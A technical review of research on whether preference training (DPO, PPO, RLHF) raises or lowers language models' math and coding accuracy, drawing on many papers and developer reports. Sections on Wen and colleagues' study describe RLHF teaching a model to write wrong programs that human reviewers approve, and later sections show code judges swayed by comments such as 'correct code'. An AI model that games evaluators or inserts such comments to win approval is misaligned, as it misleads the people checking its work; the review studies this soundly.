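Online preference training keeps DPO's loss but replaces the fixed dataset with new answers from the current policy. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for this in *RLHF Workflow*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on instruction data that included worked math, then ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the policy wrote several answers per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a pair.

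GSM8K accuracy was 74.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 79.8% after ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset and 80.7% after the online version. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.5% with ordinary DPO and 31.3% with online DPO. Both math gains over supervised fine-tuning are more than three standard errors if Dong and colleagues used the full test set, but the difference between the two kinds of DPO is too small to mean much. They suggest that the math ability came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training helped the model use it.

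Their reward model's training data included preferences on math and code as well as chat, and the policy's prompts included some from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset. To see how much this mattered, the team repeated the recipe with UltraRM-13B, an older reward model that ranked only 62.4% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 86.4% for their own. GSM8K accuracy still reached 78.9%. A third version penalized long answers, which cut the average answer on a set of hard chat prompts from 656 to 382 tokens. Its GSM8K accuracy was 78.8%, so longer answers explain at most a small part of the gain.

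### Which variables go with a gain or a loss

Whether accuracy rises or falls is most clearly connected to the strength of optimization. In *SimPO*, changing only the learning rate took the accuracy loss from negligible to 21 points. When Ivison and colleagues extended their best PPO run from one pass over the prompts to three, GSM8K accuracy peaked after the first pass while the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, weakening the KL penalty also lowered GSM8K accuracy. Dong and colleagues could raise their AlpacaEval 2 score further, to 44.8%, but only with a significant drop on academic benchmarks.

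Among the nine methods in the *SimPO* comparison, those with higher chat scores also tended to have lower math scores. The correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K scores is −0.91 on Llama-3-Instruct with the original labels, −0.66 on Mistral-Instruct, −0.56 on Llama-3-Base and −0.19 on Mistral-Base. Methods with a likelihood term gained less in chat on Llama-3-Instruct, so they may have preserved math partly because they changed the model less. Gemma-2-9B remains an exception, since its chat score rose by 21 points with no loss in math.

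The choice of algorithm has a less consistent effect. PPO beat DPO on Nectar by 5.4 points but trailed it on Chatbot Arena data. DPO by itself raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.6 points in one Llama 3 experiment and lowered it by 18.9 in another.

Better reward data usually improved math accuracy, but not enough to reverse a loss. Relabeling the *SimPO* pairs with ArmoRM improved GSM8K accuracy for seven of nine methods, but all nine stayed below the starting model. Ivison and colleagues got lower GSM8K scores when they trained reward models on a broader mix of data than when they used UltraFeedback alone. Training prompts made a large difference only when they closely matched the test and the reward model was large.

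The starting model may explain part of the disagreement over DPO. Dong and colleagues started from their own SFT model, which had no preference training. *SimPO* started its Instruct runs from Meta's finished chat model, which had already been trained with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO, so it had less room to improve and more to lose. But the two Llama 3 experiments also used different reward models, prompts and tests. The same Meta model scored 79.6% in Dong and colleagues' test and 68.7% in the leaderboard-style test, so even the starting scores are not comparable.

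## Coding experiments, and whether code that pleases people passes its tests

There is little evidence for the common claim that RLHF makes models write better-explained code that fails more tests. In an early experiment at Anthropic, conversational RLHF raised test pass rates in large code models and lowered them in small ones. In a later experiment, training against a stand-in for hurried human checking barely changed correctness, but people approved many more wrong programs, and the wrong programs became harder to read.

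### Conversational RLHF on Python models

Bai and colleagues took models that Anthropic had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub and gave them the company's standard RLHF training for a helpful and harmless assistant. The crowdworkers who supplied preferences had no instructions to probe coding ability, and most of them probably had little coding expertise. Neither the preference comparisons nor the RLHF prompts contained much code, so the reward model almost never scored a program during training. The experiment mostly measures how training on other tasks affects coding.

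RLHF lowered HumanEval pass@1 in the smaller models and raised it in the larger ones, the same pattern as on the reading and knowledge tests. The results omit the 3-billion-parameter model because RLHF was unstable on it. If the instability came from the model's small size, the results understate how much RLHF harms small models.

RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers, so the team worried that the results would depend heavily on the sampling settings. For the 52-billion-parameter models, they tried five temperatures from 0 to 1 and two values of top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. They took the best of the ten combinations for each model at each of seven values of k from 1 to 100. The RLHF model beat the model it was trained from at every k. Choosing settings on the same 164 problems used for scoring makes both scores slightly too high, but both models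 were tuned the same way.

Bai and colleagues call the gains from RLHF modest, and a good prompt raised the base code model's HumanEval score slightly more across many values of k. The prompt described a helpful, honest assistant, gave several short example dialogues, a couple of them about code, and then presented the HumanEval function as a user's request. RLHF may therefore have drawn out programming skill that the model already had, which fits the team's guess that it improved general instruction following.

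The paper's other tests gave mixed results. Code models tend to write worse programs when the prompt contains buggy code, because they continue in the same style. The RLHF models did no better than their starting models on such prompts, even after a search over sampling settings. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, RLHF made the models better at distinguishing popular answers from unpopular ones, as measured by the gap in log-probability, but worse at predicting both kinds. Popularity on Stack Overflow is a form of human approval, so this result does not show that the models got better at recognizing code that works.

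HumanEval solutions are short, and Anthropic's usual RLHF runs capped each training answer at 128 tokens, so the gain may not carry over to longer programs.

### PPO against a stand-in for hurried reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model better at a task or only better at appearing correct. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open code model, to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 APPS problems. They then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems.

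The reward in this part did not come from a chat reward model or any other learned model, because the team had too few human ratings of programs to train one. Instead, they watched how their evaluators worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest of the problem's tests, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. The APPS problems in their data have 34 tests on average, so this verifiable reward checked only a small fraction of them.

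It was quite an accurate stand-in for human judgment. Its correlation with the evaluators' ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. Correctness, defined as passing every test, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the ratings.

The evaluators were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They judged programs for 250 problems without knowing which model had written them. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. In a separate part of the study, a Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages. One version of that experiment did use a chat reward model, trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena.

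| Change after RLHF | Programming, two-test reward | Question answering, chat reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people approved | up 14.3 points | up 9.4 points |
| Correct answers | almost no change | almost no change |
| Evaluators' error rate | 31.3% to 45.7% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 29.6% to 47.9% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

The programming figures imply that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. Let $w$ be the share of programs that are wrong but approved, and $c$ the share that are correct and approved. Approval is $w + c$. If the share of correct programs stays fixed, the error rate rises with $w$ and falls with $c$, so

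$$\Delta w + \Delta c = 14.3, \qquad \Delta w - \Delta c = 14.4.$$

The solution is a rise of about 14.4 points in $w$ and no change in $c$.

The students spent 558 seconds on each of the RLHF model's programs, compared with 540 before RLHF, and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not put in less effort. The error rate rose for nine of the ten students, though with so few people the result is only just significant (p = 0.049).

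Wen and colleagues also trained a model with the full set of tests as the reward. On a subset of 160 problems, its correctness went up, while approval and the false positive rate rose much less than under the two-test reward. The PPO setup could therefore improve correctness when the reward measured it, which suggests that correctness stayed flat in the main experiment because the two-test reward was weak.

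### Individual examples with lower pass rates

One figure in the same paper shows two programs written for the same problem. The RLHF model's program passes 26.8% of the unit tests, and the starting model's passes 58.3%. The main results count a program as correct only if it passes every test, so both programs count as failures. The gap between them is therefore consistent with the finding that correctness barely changed.

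The paper's other examples are mixed. In one, the RLHF program passed 26.8% of the tests and the starting model's program passed none. In another, the RLHF program passed 32.6% and the starting model's passed 58.1%. The average share of tests passed may have fallen while strict accuracy stayed level, but we can't tell from a few examples chosen to show how programs fool evaluators.

The examples show how the student evaluators went wrong. The RLHF model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through a program) than the starting model's. They were also less likely to contain obvious hazards, such as reading past the end of a list, which the students looked for first. When the students saw no such hazards and found the code hard to follow, they relied on their own tests. In several examples, the incorrect RLHF program passed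 all of these tests, as many as five, while the starting model's program typically failed the first.

### Objections to the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at ICLR 2026. They found that the software for the programming task cut each problem description to 384 tokens. About 30 to 35% of the descriptions were longer, so the model sometimes had to solve a problem without having read all of it. The model's own programs had the same limit, which could have rewarded dense code and so caused part of the loss of readability.

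The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. In a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the programming effect. The post includes a reply from Wen's team, which argues that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning libraries and stands by the finding.

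The objections are much stronger for the question-answering part, which used the chat reward model. The software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could score arguments only on how persuasive they sounded. The ICLR Blogposts version of the critique reports a rerun that gave the full stories to both the trained model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In that rerun, training against a chat reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With Llama 3.1 but the old truncation, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 50%.

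The covariance formula predicts this. A reward model without access to the story can score right answers above wrong ones only by luck, while one that can read the story may do so even though it was trained on ordinary chat. A chat reward model can read the program it scores but does not run it, so how well it can judge correctness depends on how well it reads code.

### How well general reward models judge code

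For a long time, reward models judged code poorly. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested them on pairs of answers about chat, code, math and safety. Code and math were the hardest subjects, and many models ranked pairs in those subjects barely better than chance.

The benchmark also separates content from style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a later paper on removing such biases, explains that each answer has a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons per question. In the hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The best reward model in the 2024 test averaged 70.1% over all comparisons but only 46.6% on the hard ones, so it often scored the worse answer higher when that answer was longer or better formatted.

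*CodeScaler* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this weakness lowers a model's coding accuracy. The paper compares models trained by reinforcement learning with different sources of reward on DeepCoder, a set of about 24,000 programming problems. An 8-billion-parameter model trained against SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model, scored 7.68 points lower on average than the same model trained on actual test results. With AceCodeRM, a reward model built for code, the gap was 3.82 points. The paper's own reward model, trained on preferences between solutions to verified code problems, gave slightly better results than the tests did.

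These gaps show that training with a general reward model gets less out of a code dataset than training on test results. They do not show an alignment tax, because a model that finished 7.68 points behind test-based training may still have improved on its starting point.

### Comments that sway the judge

Developers often use language models instead of people to label preference data, as GPT-4 did for the UltraFeedback pairs in the math experiments. Any weakness in how these models judge code can therefore pass into the reward model. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested for such weaknesses in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human solution. They then changed superficial features of each program without changing what it did, and asked language models whether it was correct.

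The table converts GPT-4o's accuracy on the Python programs into the share that it accepted as correct.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Variable names replaced by long random strings | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Unused extra function | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
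| Comment that misdescribes the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

A two-word comment increased the number of wrong programs the judge accepted by a third. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove the effect, and larger models were not reliably more resistant to it. The unused function had a less consistent effect, making GPT-4o stricter on wrong Python programs but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient.

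Training on such a judge's reward would teach a policy to add the comment, but not necessarily to write worse programs. With the comment on every program, GPT-4o still accepted correct programs 43 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 48 points without it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap widened slightly, from 45 to 48 points. The comment mostly raises the scores of correct and wrong programs alike, which is one way approval can rise while the pass rate stays the same.

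The judges' ordinary mistakes are a larger problem, since GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the wrong Python programs even without tampering. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributed 37% of mistaken approvals to bugs the judge had overlooked, such as a missing check for null values that the task description explicitly asked for. The judges were also more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people, which matters for preference data made up entirely of model answers.

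### Does better-explained code fail more tests?

To confirm the common claim, a study would have to show that training on a chat reward improves a model's explanations and lowers its pass rate. Wen and colleagues come closest, but they found neither effect. Their model's wrong programs became less readable, and overall correctness stayed about level. Nothing in their reward favored explanations, either. Bai and colleagues trained on conversational preferences and saw pass rates rise in their large models, but they did not measure how well the code was explained.

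Few researchers have looked for the trade-off. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported quality gains came with no figure for correctness, and in about a quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower.

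*Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025) used preference training to tune DeepSeek-Coder to follow coding standards. Reviewers compared programs from the tuned and original models on 100 tasks, with the order varied so that it wouldn't reveal the source. They tended to prefer the tuned model's programs, and the share of functionally correct programs held steady. The reviewers saw only tasks on which both models' programs ran, so their preference is about style among programs that worked or nearly worked. The training also targeted code quality directly, unlike training against a chat reward model.

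### Expert reviewers and tests on the same patches

The clearest comparison of human approval with test results is *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

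After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR found that they would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. They rejected some AI patches for verbose or nonstandard code, and others for breaking another part of the program or failing to fix the reported problem, faults that the tests had missed.

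The opposite disagreement, where the tests reject a patch that the maintainers consider valid, was rare. It occurred on only one of the 27 bug reports covered by the 31 failing patches. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but in this setting the patches that experts approved usually passed the tests.

By contrast, Wen and colleagues' students approved almost half of the RLHF model's wrong programs. The maintainers knew their projects well, and no one had trained the models against their reviewing habits. In Wen and colleagues' study, PPO had optimized the programs to pass the kind of simple test that the students wrote. A careful reviewer's approval is good evidence that code works, but it is weaker evidence after a model has trained on a crude imitation of that reviewer.

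### Style instructions and pass rates

People who vote on code also care about things that tests do not check. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models' ratings in the coding section of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which draws on more than 800,000 votes, with two scores. One was pass@1 on ordinary benchmark problems, and the other was how often each model followed instructions about style, documentation and structure that a program can verify.

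A mix of instruction following and pass@1 matched the ratings better than either measure alone. On everyday programming tasks, instruction following was the better single predictor, with a rank correlation more than 0.1 higher than that of pass@1. On contest problems, pass@1 was better. These correlations are across models, so they do not show whether the answer a voter preferred would have passed its tests.

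In the same experiment, adding five style instructions to each problem lowered average pass@1 by about 6% of its original value, which would take a model from 50% to 47%. Applying the instructions one at a time, in a series of edits, lowered it more on the everyday tasks (9.3%). Some models' scores did not fall. Claude 4 Opus did slightly better on everyday tasks with the instructions in a single prompt, while Kimi K2's score fell 16% on contest problems. No training took place, so the drops come from having to satisfy several demands at once. A chat reward that favors documentation and tidy structure might lower accuracy in a similar way, or training might teach the model to meet both demands.

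Optimizing code for a quality score can also lower its pass rate, at least on some benchmarks. Kadam tested this with static analyzers, programs that look for style faults and likely bugs without running the code. One technique had a model repeatedly revise its code to fix the problems an analyzer reported. For the two models that were initially most accurate, this lowered pass@1 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many added tests, by up to 9.9 points, even though the method checked each revision against the public tests. A language-model judge also rated the revised code lower.

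When best-of-n sampling used a ranking weighted toward the analyzer's verdict, the programs chosen from two of Google's Gemma models passed fewer hidden tests as n grew. The covariance formula predicts this when a score favors wrong programs. But on contest problems from after the models' training cutoffs, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than sampling error. Kadam attributes much of the HumanEval+ loss to the benchmark itself, because the models had probably seen it in training and the strongest of them were already near the maximum score.

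## Stage-by-stage reports from developers of reasoning models

Some developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, publish benchmark scores after each stage of post-training. These scores show how a single model changes when its developers add a chat reward, although the same stage often includes other training. Two tables from 2025 show opposite results. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lost 2.4 points on math and 2.7 on code over two stages, the second of which used a chat reward model among other rewards. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models gained 0.7 to 3.5 points on math and 9 to 11 on code during RLHF. The conflict is smaller than it looks because most of Qwen3's math loss came before any chat reward entered its training, and some of NVIDIA's gain probably came from answers that had previously run out of tokens.

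### The four stages of Qwen3

Qwen3, built by Alibaba's Qwen team, writes a long reasoning trace before its answer in thinking mode and answers straight away in non-thinking mode. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the larger models. The team first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long worked solutions. In the second stage, called reasoning RL, they ran reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and the 235-billion-parameter model rose from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 in 170 steps.

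The third stage, thinking mode fusion, was another round of supervised fine-tuning that taught the model to skip the reasoning trace when a user asks for a quick answer. To protect the model's reasoning ability, the team had the model write the thinking-mode examples itself and filtered them before training.

The fourth stage, general RL, covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The model trained on following instructions, keeping to a format, calling software tools, answering from retrieved documents, and giving more helpful and engaging replies to open-ended requests. The rewards came from three sources. Programs checked rules such as format requirements. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an earlier chat model, scored some answers against a reference answer. A reward model trained on human preferences scored others without a reference. The team does not report how many prompts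 each source scored, so the effect of the preference-trained reward model cannot be isolated from this stage.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. In Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. IFEval tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
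| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skill at hard problems. The team accepted this loss in exchange for a more versatile model.

### How much of the loss came from general RL

Mode fusion accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME and 1.2 of the 2.7 lost on LiveCodeBench. General RL accounts for the remaining 0.5 points on AIME and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, and the reward model is only one part of that stage.

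The 0.5-point change in math is too small to distinguish from random variation. The team sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, or 1,920 in all, so 0.5 points is about 10 answers. Randomness in the answers alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of up to 1.25 points. The drop during fusion is about 36 answers, or at least 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The 1.5-point change in code is also hard to judge. The LiveCodeBench problems date from October 2024 to February 2025, and if that window holds about 200 problems, 1.5 points is three of them.

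In non-thinking mode, general RL raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and barely changed the LiveCodeBench score, which went from 31.1 to 31.3. If general RL had damaged the model's mathematical ability, math scores would probably have fallen in both modes.

Fusion can lower accuracy in thinking mode without any reward model. In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 1,500 long solutions to olympiad-level problems, mixed with 375 to 6,000 short solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy in thinking mode fell as they added more short solutions. Of the data orderings they tried, interleaving the two kinds gave the best average results, with 20.8% on the hard problems in thinking mode and 69.5% on the easy ones in non-thinking mode. Those scores are far below Qwen3-32B's, and the Qwen team used thinking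 examples generated by its own model, which may have softened the effect. The study is therefore better evidence that Qwen3 lost accuracy than of how much it lost.

### RLHF as the first stage in Nemotron-Cascade

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put RLHF at the start of reinforcement learning instead of the end. The NVIDIA team fine-tuned Alibaba's 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on worked examples, many written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. They then ran RLHF, followed by separate stages for instruction following, math, competitive programming and software engineering.

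The team's reward model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model fine-tuned on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 of the pairs came from two human-annotated sets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. To make the rest, the team gave a stronger DeepSeek model a slightly off-topic version of each prompt, then paired its poor answer with a good one from a weaker model.

The reward model could have picked up some ability to recognize sound technical answers, because HelpSteer3 includes questions about code and science and the HelpSteer2 annotators rated correctness as well as helpfulness. But it scored no math or competitive-programming prompts during RLHF, because the team had removed them from the training set. The gains below are mostly spillover from training on other subjects.

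The team ran RLHF for about 800 steps with no KL penalty. They also used a reward rule unrelated to preferences. If a model answered an English prompt partly in another language, the response got the lowest score in the batch minus 10. All the scores below are from thinking mode, except IFEval for the two-mode model.

| Benchmark | 8B, thinking only | 8B, two modes | 14B, thinking only |
|---|---|---|---|
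| AIME 2024 | 83.8 → 86.4 | 83.6 → 86.1 | 86.9 → 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.6 → 70.3 | 59.2 → 70.2 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 → 33.3 | 26.1 → 28.2 | 34.5 → 38.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 → 89.9 | 70.0 → 90.1 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| IFEval | 66.3 → 45.5 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 69.8 → 56.2 |

The code gain is large and appears in all three models, but the math gains are less certain. The largest, 3.5 points on AIME 2025, is about 67 of 1,920 answers and at least 2.4 times the standard error due to randomness in the answers. The 14-billion-parameter model's 0.7-point gain on the same exam could easily be chance. All six math changes are positive, but the models share a base family and much of their training data, so the changes are not six independent tests. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the 1-to-3-point changes in chat and knowledge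 scores after a later stage to evaluation noise and the choice of checkpoint.

Instruction-following accuracy dropped instead, by 14 to 21 points. The team attributes this to RLHF prompts that resembled those in IFEval and to a reward model that favored qualities that can conflict with strict rules. For example, people may prefer an answer that exceeds a word limit.

Of the two 8-billion-parameter models, the two-mode one was trained on the same thinking-mode examples as the other, plus answers without a trace to the same general prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models had about the same math and code scores. So teaching a model both modes need not reduce accuracy when developers mix the data from the start.

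Alibaba later went back to releasing separate thinking and non-thinking models. The thinking version of its 235-billion-parameter model scored 81.6 on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 70.7 for the original two-mode version, though the newer model probably differs in other ways.

### Why RLHF without math prompts could raise math scores

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to shorter reasoning. The reward model normally received the question and the final answer but not the reasoning. If the policy was still reasoning when it reached the training limit of 12,000 tokens, the reward model received the whole unfinished text instead. It had never been trained on such text and usually gave it a low score. The policy could therefore raise its reward by finishing sooner, and it became less wordy and repetitive.

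This behavior carried over to problems outside the RLHF prompts. On LiveCodeBench, the number of reasoning tokens fell sharply while accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. The benchmarks allowed 64,000 tokens per answer, and an answer that runs out of tokens scores zero. Small models could improve a lot by finishing more answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the team's small and medium models left 15 to 20% of their AIME answers unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens.

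The scores give a rough test of this explanation. Accuracy is the share of answers that finish, $f$, times the accuracy of the finished ones, $a$:

$$A = f \cdot a.$$

Suppose RLHF raised the share of answers the model finished, $f$, but left the accuracy of finished answers, $a$, unchanged. For the 8-billion-parameter thinking model to go from 71.6 to 75.1 on AIME 2025, at least 5% of its answers must have been unfinished before RLHF, since $f$ cannot exceed 1. That is plausible. For the rise from 59.6 to 70.3 on LiveCodeBench, at least 15% of its programs must have been unfinished at 64,000 tokens. The true share would have to be higher, because models tend to run out of tokens on hard problems, which they often get wrong even when they finish. Finishing more answers could therefore explain the whole math gain, but it could explain the whole code gain only if the model wasted tokens on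 a large scale. Cutting repetition may also have made the finished answers more accurate.

If this account is right, the useful signal was closer to a check on completeness than to a human preference, and a reward for finishing alone might have achieved much of the same effect. NVIDIA's later math stage did not test this, because its reward depended on correct answers and, in the first phase, the team skipped answers longer than 24,000 tokens instead of scoring them zero. The share of unfinished answers still fell from 30–50% at the start to about 15% after roughly 100 steps. A run on the same chat prompts that rewarded only finishing would show how much the 72-billion-parameter reward model added.

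### Larger and smaller reward models

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters and ran the same RLHF recipe against each. The policy in this comparison was an older 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on math and then code.

The policy trained with the largest reward model scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the smallest. On code benchmarks, the difference was less than 1 point. Three points is less than one AIME problem, so the math result is suggestive at best. It does agree with Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, where 70-billion-parameter reward models led to higher GSM8K scores than 13-billion-parameter ones trained on the same preferences.

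This seems to happen because small reward models score answers on style. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score dropped considerably after correcting for style. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable. The smallest reward model ranked 95.6% of the reasoning pairs in RewardBench correctly and the largest 98.4%, so the smallest made nearly three times as many mistakes. Training with small reward models was also unstable, and some runs collapsed early.

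As in Ivison and colleagues' runs, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score was not always the best, although reward models with low scores usually led to poor chat models. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark is close to saturated, with most of their candidates scoring above 90%.

### Preference training before the reasoning stage

The Allen Institute for AI tested a similar order with DPO in place of a reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One had received only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had also received DPO with delta learning, which relies more on the gap in quality between two answers than on how good either one is.

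The DPO version was the better starting point overall. The two versions finished about level on Omega, a math benchmark that the reinforcement learning targeted directly. On AIME 2025, the version without DPO improved enough to come close, but it didn't overtake the DPO version on any test. Preference training before the reasoning stage therefore did no lasting damage to math in this model. The checked rewards closed most of the gap where they applied, so the benefit of early DPO may shrink as the reasoning stage gets longer.

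DeepSeek's reasoning models are harder to interpret. The team trained DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero rather than continuing from R1-Zero. R1 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with mixed rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reinforcement learning data contained about 80,000 reasoning prompts with checkable answers and 66,000 general prompts, for which two reward models scored responses on helpfulness and harmlessness.

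| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1 scored 9.3 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese high-school olympiad, the largest math loss in any of these reports. The exam postdates the base model's training data, so leaked problems are unlikely to have inflated R1-Zero's score. But R1 gained 15.9 points on LiveCodeBench, whose problems also postdate that data. So much fine-tuning separates the two models that neither change can be attributed to the reward models.

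### A second NVIDIA model with the stages reordered

NVIDIA changed the order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), training a 30-billion-parameter model first on instruction following, then on a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output, and then with RLHF. It made the change partly because instruction-following training had lowered chat scores in its experiments, while RLHF with its new reward model had little effect on instruction following.

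That reward model was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. The RLHF stage ran for about 30 steps, down from 800 in 2025, and used a KL penalty to protect other skills. The team also adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus for good, concise answers, to keep token counts from growing quickly. They report better chat scores with no degradation in other areas.

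Yang and colleagues attribute the math loss in this pipeline to some of the stages with verifiable rewards, which shortened the reasoning traces. They recovered the loss through on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. For math, the best teacher was the model after supervised fine-tuning but before any reinforcement learning. About 30 steps of distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, while ordinary reinforcement learning on math reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

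The same company found that shorter reasoning raised accuracy in 2025 and lowered it in 2026, probably because the starting models differed. The 2025 models rambled and often failed to finish, so cutting their reasoning helped. The team says the 2026 model had much better fine-tuning data, and at 89.9% on AIME it had little unnecessary reasoning left to cut. RLHF can push length either way, since the 2025 recipe penalized unfinished answers while the 2026 recipe needed a bonus to hold length down. Developers who want to predict the effect on math should therefore check how many answers the model leaves unfinished before RLHF.

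### Possible reasons for the split

Room for improvement does not explain why accuracy fell for Qwen3-32B but rose for the Nemotron-Cascade models. On AIME 2024, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter thinking model scored 83.8 before RLHF, the same as Qwen3-32B after reasoning RL. NVIDIA's model then rose to 86.4, while Qwen3-32B fell to 81.4.

The mix of rewards explains more of the difference between Qwen's and NVIDIA's results. Qwen's general RL trained chat quality and instruction following together, while NVIDIA trained them one after the other, so it is fairer to compare Qwen's results with NVIDIA's after both stages. After instruction-following training, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter thinking model scored higher than it originally had by 1.8 points on AIME 2024, 0.7 points on AIME 2025 and 9.4 points on LiveCodeBench. On this comparison, the two developers' math results differ by little more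 than noise, but their code results still disagree.

Instruction-following training alone lowered that model's AIME 2025 score by 2.8 points, even though the reward included a rule-based check. The scores of NVIDIA's other two models did not fall at that stage. Wang and colleagues say that this kind of training makes answers less varied and reasoning shorter. Part of Qwen3's small drop could therefore come from the rule-checked tasks in general RL, and the preference-trained reward model might have had no effect on math or even a slightly positive one.

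The Qwen team also tested under tighter token limits, allowing 38,912 tokens on AIME and 32,768 on LiveCodeBench, while NVIDIA allowed 64,000 on both. If general RL made Qwen3's reasoning longer, the tighter limits would have cut off more answers and lowered the code score more than the math score, because the code limit was lower. Token counts after each stage would show whether this happened, but the Qwen team's stage-by-stage table contains only scores.

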